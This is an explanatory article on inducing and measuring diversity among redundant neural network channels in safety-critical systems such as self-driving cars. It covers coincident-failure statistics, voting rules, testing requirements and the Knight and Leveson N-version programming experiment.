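# Techniques for inducing diversity among redundant neural network channels

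## What are redundant neural network channels, and what does diversity mean for them?

Redundant neural network channels are two or more neural networks that perform the same task in one system, so that the system can still act correctly when one of them is wrong. Engineers study them mainly for machines that can hurt people, and self-driving cars are the usual example. Suppose a car uses two networks to brake automatically for pedestrians. Each network receives camera images and reports where the people are, and the car brakes when either network reports someone in the car's path. A pedestrian then goes undetected only if both networks miss them at once. Diversity means differences between the networks that lead them to fail on different images. It makes the second network more useful by making these joint misses rarer.

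The simplest second network is a copy of the first. A copy gives no protection against a mistake that the network has learned, because a trained network always gives the same output for the same image. Doran and Reif (2020), in *Examining Redundancy in the Context of Safe Machine Learning*, checked this by presenting one image 10,000 times to a network that reads handwritten digits, and the output never changed. They then skipped the experiment with two identical networks, since a comparison could reveal only random hardware errors, such as a bit that flips in memory. Detecting those errors has some value, but every copy contains the same design errors. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) explain in *Modelling software design diversity* that ordinary software behaves the same way. A program that has failed once on some input will fail on it every time until somebody removes the fault.

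So the two networks have to differ, and even that may not be enough. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body, drove three 2023 car models at 25 mph towards a dummy crossing a dark test track, varying the dummy's clothes and the street lighting. According to IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025), neither the Honda CR-V nor the Mazda CX-5 slowed at any light level when the dummy wore reflective strips on its limbs. The Subaru Forester stopped in time in all but one of its runs. When the dummy wore a reflective jacket, the Honda again did not slow, while the Mazda lost more than half its speed on average.

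If one car had both the Honda's and the Mazda's detectors, it would have coped better with the jacket than with the Honda's detector alone, but it would still have driven straight at a road worker in reflective strips. This is a thought experiment, because IIHS measured whole braking systems, whatever software they ran, and had no explanation for the two failures. Newer cars generally do better at night. *AAA*, an article in AASHTO Journal, reports tests by the motoring association of that name in which night-time impact avoidance rose from zero in 2019 to 60% in 2025. The effect of high-visibility clothing still ranged from better avoidance to a complete loss of detection.

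### Channels, and how they fail together

In safety engineering, a channel is a complete path from input to output that can perform the task without the other paths. *Choosing Effective Methods for Design Diversity* (Popov, Strigini and Romanovsky, 1999) describes nuclear plant protection channels that independently read plant data, process it and can trigger a shutdown. In the car, a channel would be a camera, the network behind it and the code that turns the network's output into a request to brake. If both networks share one camera, only the parts after the camera are redundant, and a dirty lens can make both networks fail.

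The dirty lens is a common-cause failure. Electropedia's *common cause failures* (2015), an entry in the International Electrotechnical Commission's online vocabulary, defines these as failures of several items that one would otherwise consider independent, all resulting from a single cause, and notes that they make redundancy less effective. A coincident error is an input on which all the channels are wrong at once. The wrong answers need not match. If one network labels a cyclist a lamp post and the other labels the cyclist a shadow, the error is still coincident. Common causes produce many coincident errors, though two networks will also both be wrong on some inputs by chance.

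How many channels must be right depends on what the system can do with their outputs. A k-out-of-n system works if at least k of its n channels are right. Salako and Strigini (2013) distinguish the parallel (1-out-of-n) arrangement, in which one correct channel is enough, from the voted arrangement, which needs a majority. A 1-out-of-2 system suits a reactor because the plant can shut down whenever either channel signals a shutdown, without determining which channel is right. A network that reads road signs has no such default. If one channel outputs "turn left" and the other "turn right", one correct channel is not enough unless the system can also tell which one it is.

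Failure rates also depend on the setting. Littlewood and colleagues stress that a program's reliability is always its reliability in one environment, and that the methods they review could not transfer a prediction from one environment to another. In machine learning, distribution shift is a difference between the inputs a network receives in use and those in its training and testing. The dummies in the standard IIHS pedestrian test wear black shirts and blue trousers, so a road worker in reflective strips is a shift from that test. Two networks could fail on quite different images in the test but on the same images after the shift.

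### Three ways to combine detections

An object detector returns a list of boxes, each with a category and a confidence score. In *Ensemble Methods for Object Detection*, Casado-García and Heras combine several lists by pooling all the boxes and grouping those that have the same category and overlap enough. Two boxes overlap enough if the area they share is more than half of the area they cover together. The size of a group shows how many detectors found that object. The affirmative rule keeps every group, the consensus rule keeps a group if more than half of the detectors contributed to it, and the unanimous rule keeps it only if they all did.

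Casado-García and Heras illustrate this with a picture of a person, a horse and a dog. One detector finds the person and the horse, another finds the person and the dog, and a third finds the person, the dog and an undefined region.

| Rule | Boxes kept in the example | Enough to miss an object | Enough to raise a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept any (affirmative) | Person, horse, dog, undefined region | All three detectors miss it | One detector reports it |
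| Majority (consensus) | Person, dog | Two detectors miss it | Two detectors report it |
| Unanimous | Person | One detector misses it | All three detectors report it |

Accepting any detection reduces missed objects, because one detector can find what another misses, but it increases false alarms, because every detector's false alarms are accepted too. In k-out-of-n terms, three detectors under this rule form a 1-out-of-3 system against missed pedestrians and a 3-out-of-3 system against false alarms, since a single false report is enough to apply the brakes. Braking hard for no reason on a motorway is also dangerous, so accepting every detection is not necessarily the safer choice for a car. Casado-García and Heras expect the majority rule to strike the better balance in general, but say that accepting any detection can still work better when the detectors miss many objects and seldom raise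 false alarms.

With only two detectors, "consensus" can name opposite rules, depending on the threshold. If consensus requires more than half of the detectors, both must agree, so the rule becomes the same as the unanimous rule. This happened in *Evaluating object detector ensembles for improving the robustness of artifact detection* (2022), a study of endoscopy video with two detectors. Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, define consensus as half or more, so a pair of detectors accepts whatever either one reports.

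A vote can also end without an answer. In *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting*, Gao, Wen and Machida (2025) give the example of three networks that assign one traffic sign to three different classes. They consider giving the networks unequal weights, or adding up the probabilities that each network assigns to each class, so that some answer always wins. Doran and Reif instead treat "undecided" as a separate outcome. Whether that outcome is safe depends on what the machine does next. In a simulated car that Wen, Mendonça and colleagues describe in *Enhancing Autonomous Vehicle Safety through N-version Machine Learning Systems*, the vehicle does not update its speed or acceleration when the vote fails. This is harmless on an empty road but can be dangerous behind a stopped lorry. Nagao and Machida also point out that no voting rule can recover from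 an error that all the versions share.

### Ensembles and redundant channels

A system has redundant neural network channels so that if one fails, another can still give a correct output. The main measure is therefore how often they all fail together. Most people who train several networks for one task want higher average accuracy instead. They build an ensemble, a set of networks whose outputs they average or put to a vote, and judge it by the score of the combined output.

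These aims can favour different networks. Suppose that two networks each fail on the same 5 of 1,000 test images, while two others each fail on 10 images, with none in common. Someone choosing by average accuracy would take the first pair. But as a 1-out-of-2 system, the first pair fails on 5 images, while the second fails on none of the test images.

Ensembles and redundant channels can also differ in how their networks are connected. Casado-García and Heras mention ensembles that merge features from several sources before a single shared stage proposes where the objects might be. That may well raise accuracy, but the members are not redundant channels, because a fault in the shared stage affects all of them. The distinction is not quite as sharp as Wen and colleagues suggest when they say that ensemble learning combines weak learners into a better model, whereas their own approach takes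 finished networks as black boxes and combines them in operation. Strong detectors go into ensembles as well, and *A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety* (2025) counts deep ensembles, in which developers train one architecture several times from different random starting weights, among the ways to obtain diverse versions. The paper also describes the errors of such networks as independent, but different starting weights do not guarantee independence, so it has to be measured. The same networks can serve as an ensemble or as redundant channels, but they have to pass a different test in each role.

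### Different designs, different outputs, different errors

Popov and colleagues observed in 1999 that engineers were using "diversity" to mean several things. For example, a project manager decides that two teams will use different programming languages, which makes the development processes differ. The resulting programs then differ internally. Engineers hope that the programs also contain different faults and, if so, that they fail on different inputs. The earlier differences are only means to that last one, and Popov and colleagues add that without more analysis nobody can be sure those means are even necessary.

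For neural networks, it helps to distinguish differences in design, output and error. Anyone with access to two networks can see a difference in design, such as a different arrangement of layers or set of training images, without running them. Networks differ in output when they give different answers to the same image. Their disagreement is the share of images on which this happens, and engineers can measure it without knowing the right answers, even while the car is driving. A difference in error takes more work to establish because someone has to supply the right answers.

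Disagreement is easy to measure, but it can be a misleading stand-in for diversity. Two networks may both be wrong whether they agree or disagree. For example, both may read a 20 sign as 70, or one may read it as 70 and the other as 50. If a sign has one correct reading, disagreement proves only that at least one network is wrong.

*N-version Machine Learning Models for Safety Critical Systems* (Machida, 2019) defines the diversity of two models by how little overlap there is between the inputs on which they fail. By that definition, two networks with completely different designs have no diversity if they fail on the same images.

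### From N-version programming to N-version machine learning

Machida's paper borrowed the idea of N-version programming from conventional software. In this method, which Algirdas Avizienis and Liming Chen set out in 1977, developers independently write two or more programs to the same specification, and the programs run side by side. Industry adopted it in various forms. Popov and colleagues report that by 1999 one railway signalling system used C in one channel and assembly language in another, and Airbus had used automatically generated code alongside a conventionally developed version. Theory and experiments, the best known by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, disproved some developers' assumption that such programs would fail independently.

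Machida saw two differences between networks and the programs they replace. A network learns from examples instead of following a specification, so its errors come mainly from the learning algorithm and the training data. Its output is also sensitive to small changes in the input, so a network that misses an object in one camera's image may find it in the image from a second camera at a slightly different angle. Even two copies of one network can therefore help, provided that they receive different inputs. Machida calls this input diversity, and a system can combine it with model diversity, which comes from using different networks.

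Research on N-version machine learning has since moved beyond images. *Tail-aware N-version Machine Learning Models for Reliable API Recommendation* (2026) applies the approach to models that suggest sequences of API calls, with a filter that drops doubtful suggestions before the final choice.

*Multi-version Machine Learning and Rejuvenation for Resilient Perception in Safety-critical Systems*, by Wen, Mendonça and colleagues, describes a 2025 design for self-driving cars that illustrates the current form of redundant channels, though its driving tests took place in a simulator. Three machine learning modules run in parallel and send their outputs to a voter. While all three work, at least two must be right. If one stops, both of the others must be right, and the voter skips the decision when they differ. If only one works, the voter accepts its output. A separate mechanism restarts a randomly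 chosen module at regular intervals, for example by reloading it from a safe place in memory.

The restarts clear out corrupted memory and intruders, but a learned mistake is also in the safe copy, so it remains unless the restart loads a different version, which the design allows. The car relies on differences between the modules to protect against learned mistakes. Wen and colleagues do not assume that these differences make the errors independent, and their reliability model includes a factor for shared errors. The model does assume that the voter and the restart mechanism never fail, although each is a single component on which all three channels depend.

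### Five sources of diversity

Developers have five main ways to make channels differ. They can train the networks on different data, so that a gap or labelling mistake in one training set need not recur in the other. They can give the work to separate teams, who may make different choices and so different mistakes. They can use a different architecture (arrangement of layers and operations) for each channel, in the hope that the channels will make errors on different images. They can change the loss, the quantity that training minimises, to reward the networks directly for differing. Finally, they can give the channels signals from different sensors, such as a camera and a lidar, which measures distances with laser light. Darkness may then spoil the camera's images without affecting the lidar's measurements.

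## How are coincident errors measured, and how rare must they be?

To test whether any of these five methods works, engineers have to count how often two channels fail together and compare that count with the number expected by chance. Networks that share even a few weaknesses fail together far more often than that, which cancels most of the benefit of the second channel.

### The joint failure rate of two channels

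Suppose that each channel fails on a randomly drawn input with probability p. For each channel, record a 1 when it fails and a 0 when it is right. Both records then have mean p and variance p(1 − p). Multiply the two records, and the product is 1 only where both channels fail, so its mean is the joint failure rate. The covariance of the records is that mean minus p², the rate at which unrelated channels would fail together. Dividing the covariance by the variance gives the error correlation:

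ρ = (joint failure rate − p²) / (p(1 − p))

Solving for the joint failure rate gives:

joint failure rate = p² + ρp(1 − p)

The first term is coincidence and the second is the excess. If each channel fails on one input in 10,000 (p = 0.0001), the formula gives these results:

| Error correlation ρ | Joint failure rate | Roughly one joint failure in |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00000001 | 100 million inputs |
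| 0.01 | 0.000001 | 1 million inputs |
| 0.5 | 0.00005 | 20,000 inputs |

Even a correlation of 0.01 makes joint failures about 100 times as common when each channel fails on one in 10,000 inputs. Dividing the formula by p gives the probability that the second channel fails once the first has failed, p + ρ(1 − p), which is close to ρ when p is small. At ρ = 0.01, the second channel therefore also fails on about one in 100 of the inputs on which the first fails, compared with one in 10,000 without correlation. At ρ = 0.5, adding the second channel only halves the failure rate.

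The coincidence and correlation terms are equal when ρ is about as large as p, and the correlation term dominates when ρ is larger. More reliable channels therefore need a lower correlation to keep that term from dominating. If developers make both channels ten times as reliable and ρ stays the same, the coincidence term falls a hundredfold but the correlation term falls only tenfold.

A value of ρ from a benchmark is weak evidence of what ρ would be if errors were much rarer. Researchers usually measure it on networks that are wrong on several per cent of the images, because they need errors to count. At p = 0.0001, a test of 10,000 images would contain about one failure per channel, too few to give a useful correlation.

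The correlation coefficient ρ is also a poor guide when the channels differ in quality. Suppose one channel fails on 1 input in 100, the other fails on 1 in 10,000, and the worse channel fails whenever the better one does. The worse channel then never gives a correct output when the better one fails, but ρ is only about 0.1.

### Other measures, and how they can mislead

Researchers use several other measures, which are easiest to compare on the same results. In a hypothetical example, developers test two road-sign classifiers, A and B, on 1,000 images, retrain them to differ more, and test them again.

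| Result | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 850 | 660 |
| Only A right | 50 | 140 |
| Only B right | 50 | 140 |
| Both wrong, same answer | 30 | 40 |
| Both wrong, different answers | 20 | 20 |

The counts lead to the following values:

| Measure | Before | After | Needs the right answers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint failure rate | 5% | 6% | Yes |
| Error correlation ρ | 0.44 | 0.13 | Yes |
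| Error consistency κ | 0.44 | 0.13 | Yes |
| Error inconsistency | 10% | 28% | Yes |
| Disagreement | 12% | 30% | No |
| Coverage (Cov) | 95% | 94% | Yes |
| Certainty (Cer) | 85% | 66% | Yes |

The retraining improved ρ but made the system worse. Each classifier is now wrong on 200 images instead of 100, so although a smaller proportion of their errors overlap, the number of images on which both are wrong has risen from 50 to 60. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic, 2021) reports the same effect in real networks. Pushing five networks hard to differ lowered their average ρ from 0.70 to 0.43 but raised the share of images that all five got wrong from about 4% to 7%.

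If the developers had instead corrected the 100 images on which only one classifier was wrong, ρ would have risen to 1 with no change in joint failures. Reporting ρ without the failure rates is therefore unsafe.

*Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) introduced error consistency to study whether image classifiers and people find the same pictures hard. The measure adapts Cohen's kappa, a statistic social scientists use to compare two people's ratings. The calculation starts from the share of images on which the models are either both right or both wrong, which is 90% before retraining. Two models that are each right 90% of the time would match in this way on 82% of images by chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). The models exceed chance by 8 points out of a possible 18, so κ is 0.44.

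Geirhos and colleagues decline to compare κ with Pearson correlation because they consider correlation an unsuitable measure of agreement. For records of right and wrong answers, the two measures differ little. They are equal when both models are equally accurate, and otherwise κ is somewhat closer to zero, so κ has the same weakness as ρ. Geirhos and colleagues also had to simulate the range of values that chance produces, because Cohen's original confidence interval was wrong. They require models that are neither near-perfect nor guessing, which is a problem here because a channel fit for a car should be near-perfect.

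Error inconsistency is the share of inputs on which exactly one of two models is right. Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk (2021), in *No One Representation to Rule Them All*, chose it because those are the inputs on which combining two models can turn a wrong answer into a right one. The joint failure rate equals the average failure rate of the two channels minus half the error inconsistency. Before retraining, the joint failure rate is 10% − 5% = 5%, and afterwards it is 20% − 14% = 6%.

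At a fixed average failure rate, more error inconsistency means fewer joint failures. If the average changes, error inconsistency can rise because the models got worse. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues guarded against this by comparing mostly models with 74% to 78% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs. Even within that range, replacing one model of a pair with another that is four percentage points less accurate adds two points to the joint failure rate if error inconsistency stays the same.

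Disagreement between two classifiers can be measured without labels. It covers the images on which exactly one classifier is right, plus those on which both are wrong in different ways. At least one classifier is wrong whenever the two disagree about a sign, so their average failure rate is at least half the disagreement rate. A sudden rise in disagreement is therefore a useful warning. But disagreement gives no upper bound on joint failures, because without labels the 30 images that both classifiers misread identically look the same as 30 correct answers.

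Cov is the share of inputs on which at least one channel is right, and Cer is the share on which all of them are. Cov equals one minus the joint failure rate, so it is the most direct of these measures for a 1-out-of-n system. Nagao and Machida treat Cov and Cer as the upper and lower limits on the system's accuracy under any voting rule. The lower limit assumes that the rule never discards a unanimous correct answer.

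The upper limit holds for rules that pick one of the channels' answers, but not for every rule. For example, one network might give "lamp post" a probability of 50% and "cyclist" 45%, while the other gives "shadow" 50% and "cyclist" 45%. Both networks' top answers are wrong, but adding their probabilities gives the correct answer, "cyclist".

Nagao and Machida also warn that a high Cer is not always good, because combining channels that are right on the same inputs may bring little benefit. Their ideal is a high Cov with a sufficiently low Cer, but this makes sense only if the channels' accuracy stays fixed. In the example, Cer falls from 85% to 66% with no gain. With two channels, Cov and Cer always add up to twice the average accuracy, so Cer adds no information if Cov and the average accuracy are already known. In object detection, one missed object makes a whole image count as wrong,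 so Nagao and Machida devised a version that counts objects.

### How rare is rare enough?

The acceptable joint failure rate depends on how serious the consequences of a failure are. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a NASA paper by Butler and Finelli on conventional software, gives the usual requirement for life-critical systems as a failure probability of 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁹ for a mission of one to ten hours.

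Gottschalk and colleagues estimated a tolerable rate of fatal perception errors for self-driving cars from German traffic in 2019, when human drivers covered at least 250 million km per fatal accident. They assumed that the public would want machines to be 10 to 100 times safer, and that perception errors could account for between a tenth and a half of the remaining risk. The least strict combination allows one fatal accident caused by perception in 5 billion km, or a probability of 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ per kilometre. Gottschalk and colleagues acknowledge that these safety factors and fractions are guesses.

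Testing the whole system directly against such a target takes a great deal of driving, because a system that only just misses the target has a good chance of completing a short test without a failure. To reduce that chance to α, the test must run without failure for a distance of −ln(α) divided by the tolerable rate. For α = 5%, −ln(α) is about 3, so the distance is about 15 billion km. At one image every 10 metres, that comes to 1.5 trillion images, which Gottschalk and colleagues estimated would cost over a trillion euros to label.

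*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) takes the same formula from ISO 21448, the international standard on hazards that arise without any malfunction, for instance because a sensor or algorithm is not good enough for the situation. The example in the standard uses a confidence of only 67%. Raising it to 99% more than quadruples the required test distance, and a single failure during the test means starting again.

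### What independence would save

Redundancy could reduce the amount of testing needed. If two channels fail independently, the system meets its target when each channel's failure probability is no higher than the square root of the system's tolerable failure probability. That is about 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ per kilometre, or one failure in 71,000 km. Engineers could then test each channel separately, at a slightly stricter confidence level because both must pass. The two tests together take about 520,000 km, or 52 million images. Gottschalk and colleagues calculate that this reduces testing by a factor of 28,712.

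The exact factor means little because it depends on what counts as one trial. Here, each kilometre is a trial. If each image were a trial, the same formula would give a factor of about 287,000. Neither unit gives truly independent trials, because a pedestrian stays in view for many images and bad light may last for many kilometres. But the saving is very large for any reasonable choice of trial.

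Most of the saving disappears at ρ = 0.01. The joint failure rate is then roughly 0.01 × p, so each channel may fail only about 100 times as often as the whole system. In the example, that is once in 50 million km, instead of once in 71,000 km if failures were independent. This limits the saving to a factor of about 100, and testing the two channels separately at stricter confidence reduces it to about 40. The best case still needs 37 billion images. A third channel improves on this by only another factor of ten, if its failures have a correlation of 0.01 with the joint failures of the first two. Gottschalk and colleagues add that correlations as low as 0.01 are rare, and those of their own networks were at least ten times higher.

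### Proving that the correlation is low

Even if a developer has built two channels with ρ = 0.01, someone still has to demonstrate it. By the approximation above, this means showing that the second channel fails on at most one in 100 of the inputs on which the first fails. Showing this with 95% confidence takes about 300 failures of the first channel, with the second channel right every time. At one failure per 50 million km, collecting 300 failures takes 15 billion km, the same distance as the direct test.

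In a 1-out-of-2 system, a joint failure is a system failure, so evidence that joint failures are rare enough is also evidence that system failures are rare enough. Checking a higher permitted ρ would take fewer failures, but the channels would have to be more reliable, so each failure would take longer to find.

Gottschalk and colleagues reach the same conclusion by another route. To get most of the benefit of independence, ρ must be no larger than p, the square root of the tolerable rate. They assume that the true ρ is zero and use Ronald Fisher's result that an estimate of ρ from N inputs is roughly normally distributed around zero, with standard deviation 1/√N. Estimating ρ to within p then takes about z²/p² inputs, where z depends on the confidence level. Since p² is the tolerable rate, the number of inputs needed is again inversely proportional to that rate. Their values of z², from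 2.7 to 13.8, are for a one-sided test, although their formula is two-sided and would give 3.8 to 15.1. A one-sided test seems the better choice, because only a high ρ is dangerous.

The normal approximation is the weaker step. With that many inputs, independent channels would produce only about 3 to 14 joint failures. A count that small does not follow a normal curve, because it cannot go below zero and is sometimes much higher than average.

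A Poisson distribution, the standard one for counts of rare events, is more suitable here. Allowing ρ to be as large as p doubles the joint failure rate, so the test has to rule out rates above twice the tolerable one. If joint failures occur as often as independence predicts, reaching 95% confidence takes about six of them, or 30 billion km. If none occur, 7.5 billion km are enough, but independent channels would go that far without a joint failure only about 22% of the time. The direct test needs 15 billion km without a failure. The approximation is therefore wrong in detail, but the conclusion doesn't depend on it.

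Butler and Finelli had already pointed out that, for conventional software, the formula for the system's failure rate doesn't multiply joint failure probabilities by anything small, so testers have to measure them directly. They imagined two versions of a program that each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in 10 million hours. The correlation is again about 0.01, and joint failures are 1,000 times as frequent as they would be if the versions failed independently. Yet a 100-year test would probably contain no joint failures, and the testers might conclude that the versions were independent.

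### Ways to need less evidence

The calculation of the distances above in effect treats every joint miss as fatal, because a test on recorded images contains missed pedestrians but no deaths. Many misses are harmless, because the person is not in the car's path or the network detects them in the next image. Betschinske and colleagues describe allowing for this by dividing the tolerable rate of harm by the probability that a hazardous error leads to harm.

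If only one joint miss in 1,000 were fatal, the direct test would shrink from 15 billion to 15 million km, which a large fleet can drive. The test needed to check ρ would shrink by the same factor, so it would still be about as long as the direct test. But somebody would have to justify the one-in-1,000 figure, which may change with the system.

Direct testing has also progressed further than seemed likely in 2021. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, reports 271 million miles (437 million km) without a human driver up to June 2026. Its cars had 95% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a statistically significant difference. The company says it does not yet have enough miles to assess deaths alone. The distance driven is about 3% of the 15 billion km in the German example, and it combines successive software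 releases, whereas the calculation assumes one unchanging system. The figures also describe whole cars, so they can't be used to estimate ρ for the channels inside.

Testers might reach the first channel's 300 failures in less distance by seeking out difficult places instead of driving at random. They would then need to correct the results for oversampling hard cases, using a statistical method called importance sampling. Betschinske and colleagues found nobody who had worked out how much road testing this would save. The saving is difficult to estimate because so many features of a route can affect how the car behaves.

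A log of each channel's separate failures may also contain useful information that a log of system failures lacks. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000) examined this with Bayesian statistics in *Assessing the Reliability of Diverse Fault-Tolerant Systems*. An assessor starts with a range of beliefs about the joint failure rate and updates it with test results. In one example, channel A fails on 1 demand in 1,000 and channel B on 1 in 2,000, and 10,000 test demands produce no joint failure. An assessor who sees only that the system never failed can be 95% sure that the joint failure rate is below 0.000286. If the log also shows ten failures of A alone and five of B alone, the limit falls to 0.00018.

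That helps, but not by the orders of magnitude that independence would bring. With one standard choice of starting beliefs, the Dirichlet distribution, the extra log makes no difference. The log can even raise the limit, which becomes 0.000485 if neither channel fails in the 10,000 demands. This happens because the assessor already knows how often each channel fails, and a log with no failures is more likely when the failures fall on the same few demands than when they are spread over many.

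Berk, Kroll and colleagues (2017) are more hopeful in *Bayesian Test Design for Reliability Assessments of Safety-Relevant Environment Sensors*. They model a car that combines its sensors' outputs by majority vote, and find that test drives can establish its reliability if the sensors' errors are only weakly dependent. Their statistics are consistent with those of Gottschalk and colleagues, who also find that weak enough dependence greatly reduces the testing needed. The two groups disagree about whether weak dependence can be assumed.

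ISO 21448 lets developers use redundancy to reduce testing. Betschinske and colleagues explain that developers must first analyse whether the channels share any causes of failure, then either rule these out or include them in the statistics. This requires detailed knowledge of the system's internals, and it usually works only for parts of a function, because a second, fully independent emergency braking channel is seldom affordable or even desirable. The analysis replaces billions of kilometres of testing with an argument about why the channels should fail on different inputs, and the strength of that argument depends on how well the developers understand why channels fail on the same ones.

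## Why do separately developed channels fail on the same inputs?

Experiments on ordinary software in the 1980s showed that separate development does not produce enough diversity, even though people who never speak to each other cannot copy each other's mistakes. The mathematical explanation also applies to neural networks.

### The Knight and Leveson experiment

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports a 1984 test of whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program for the same simple anti-missile system. The program reads radar echoes as points on a plane, checks 15 conditions (for example, whether certain points fit inside a circle of a given radius) and decides whether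 to launch an interceptor. The students could use any reference book but were not allowed to discuss the project with each other.

Each finished version had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson drew a new set for each version, because a common set would have removed the same faults from all of them. They then ran all 27 versions on one million random inputs and counted a failure whenever any of a version's 241 results differed from the reference program's.

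Six of the versions never failed, and the average failure rate was 0.07%. Knight and Leveson used the individual failure rates to calculate how often two or more versions would fail on the same input if their failures were independent. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), a blog post that repeats the calculation, gives about 127 of the million inputs. The actual number was 1,255, which is 100 standard deviations higher. An excess of 2.33 standard deviations would have been enough to reject independence with 99% confidence.

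Some pairs failed together much more often than others. Version 8, from Virginia, failed on 323 inputs, and version 20, from Irvine, failed on all of them. If their failures had been independent, the expected number of shared failures would have been 0.3.

About half of the faults involved more than one version. For instance, three points lie on a straight line if the angle they form is 0° or 180°, and more than one student forgot the second case. This mistake made one version fail 231 times and another only 37 times, but the first failed whenever the second did.

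### The objections and the reply

Algirdas Avizienis, one of the inventors of N-version programming, and several of his former students argued that a more disciplined process would have removed most of these faults. Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, nearly five years after first publishing the result.

The critics considered 200 acceptance tests far too few for critical software. Knight and Leveson replied that the students had already tested their own programs, and that the 200 tests were only meant to keep unsuitable versions out of the experiment. More testing might not have helped much, since Shimeall and Leveson had found in another experiment that extensive testing was unlikely to catch the faults behind correlated failures. One possible reason is that testers overlook the same cases as programmers.

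Avizienis also thought that a six-page specification left little room for diversity, compared with the 64-page specification for a later experiment at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). The reply was that the longer document prescribed algorithms and data structures, so it gave the programmers fewer choices.

The critics pointed out that the UCLA experiment had produced very few identical faults. Knight and Leveson objected to counting only identical faults, because different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. The UCLA team had not published the data needed to test whether the programs failed independently. A team led by NASA ran that test on 20 programs from four universities and rejected independence too (*An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*).

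The objection that the participants were students is harder to dismiss. Knight and Leveson accepted that professionals might produce somewhat different results, but saw no reason to expect fewer coincident failures from them. One participant with more than ten years of professional experience made faults that caused failures on the same inputs as the faults of a student with no professional experience.

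Knight and Leveson's experiment covered only one small program, and redundancy did reduce failures in it. A majority vote of three versions failed on 0.004% of inputs on average, well under a tenth of the rate for a single version. But a majority vote of independent versions with the same individual failure rates would have failed on only about 0.0001%.

### How uneven difficulty makes failures dependent

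The students gave surprisingly similar answers when Knight and Leveson asked them which parts of the problem were hardest. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) showed that shared difficulty is enough to make failures dependent, even if the programs have no faults in common.

Eckhardt and Lee consider all the programs that a development process might produce. For each input x, the difficulty function θ(x) is the proportion of those programs that fail on x. Suppose a developer draws two programs at random from this population and runs both on a random input. Each program fails with probability Eθ, the average of θ(x) over all inputs, weighted by how often each occurs.

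On one particular input x, both programs fail with probability θ(x) × θ(x), because the developer drew them independently. Averaging over all inputs gives a joint failure rate of E(θ²). The variance of any quantity is the average of its square minus the square of its average, so:

joint failure rate = (Eθ)² + Var θ

The first term is the rate at which two versions would fail together if their failures were independent. The second, Var θ, is zero if all inputs that occur in use are equally difficult and positive otherwise, so any variation in difficulty makes the versions fail together more often than that. Var θ equals the excess term ρp(1 − p) in the earlier formula for the joint failure rate.

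The two programs fail independently on any given input, but their failures are dependent when the input is unknown. If one program has failed, the input is probably a hard one, so the other is more likely to have failed too.

Suppose many teams train networks to read the same 10,000 road signs, and the average network misreads 30 of them. The number of signs that two networks both misread depends on how difficulty is spread across the signs.

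| Spread of difficulty | Misread by one network | Misread by both | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| All signs equally hard (θ = 0.003) | 30 | 0.09 | 0 |
| 100 signs in low sun with θ = 0.3, the rest always read correctly | 30 | 9 | 0.3 |
| 30 signs with θ = 1, the rest always read correctly | 30 | 30 | 1 |

If two networks each misread 30% of the 100 hard signs, both misread the same 9 signs on average. That is 100 times as many joint failures as there would be if the networks failed independently across all signs, even though neither team copied the other. Adding a third network with the same failure rate on hard signs reduces the number that every network misreads to 2.7.

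Majority voting can even make errors more likely on very hard inputs. If θ = 0.6 for some sign, a single network has a 60% chance of misreading it, but the chance that most networks misread it is 65% in a group of three and 68% in a group of five.

The model gives an average over all the pairs that a process could produce, and a particular pair can be much better or worse. Still, it explains something that had puzzled Knight and Leveson. Many of their coincident failures came from faults that looked unrelated, sometimes in quite different parts of the two programs, but the same inputs triggered them.

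### Choosing two different processes

In the Eckhardt and Lee model, both versions come from the same process. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended it to versions that developers produce by different methods. If process A has the difficulty function θ_A and process B has θ_B, both versions fail on input x with probability θ_A(x) × θ_B(x). The average over all inputs is:

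joint failure rate = Eθ_A × Eθ_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

A covariance can be zero or negative, while a variance is never negative. The covariance is positive if inputs that are hard for A tend to be hard for B, and negative if they tend to be easy for B. Suppose that each network from process A has a 30% chance of misreading each of 100 signs in low sun, each network from process B has a 30% chance of misreading each of 100 other signs covered in snow, and both read all other signs correctly. Two separately trained networks from A would both misread nine signs on average, as would two from B. A network from A and a network from B would never misread the same sign.

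Separate teams that follow the same process can at best achieve independent failures. Teams with different processes can in principle do better than independence, but this helps very little when failures are rare. Nearly all of the benefit comes from removing the positive covariance, which accounts for nine joint failures in the example, while going beyond independence removes only the remaining 0.09.

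A mixed pair, with one version from each process, fails jointly no more often than the average of an A pair and a B pair, because the product of two numbers is never greater than the average of their squares. Mixing therefore makes sense if nobody knows which process is better, but two versions from the better process can share fewer failures than a mixed pair. Suppose each network from A has a 10% chance of misreading each of 100 hard signs, and each network from B has a 50% chance. Two networks from A then share one failure on average, while a mixed pair shares five.

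Developers who want to force diversity therefore have to find methods that have trouble with different inputs.

### Language models from different companies

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, provide a natural experiment in separate development because competing companies build them with different staff and keep many of the details secret. Their tasks are very different from detecting pedestrians, but researchers can compare many more models and test questions than any experiment with separate teams could include.

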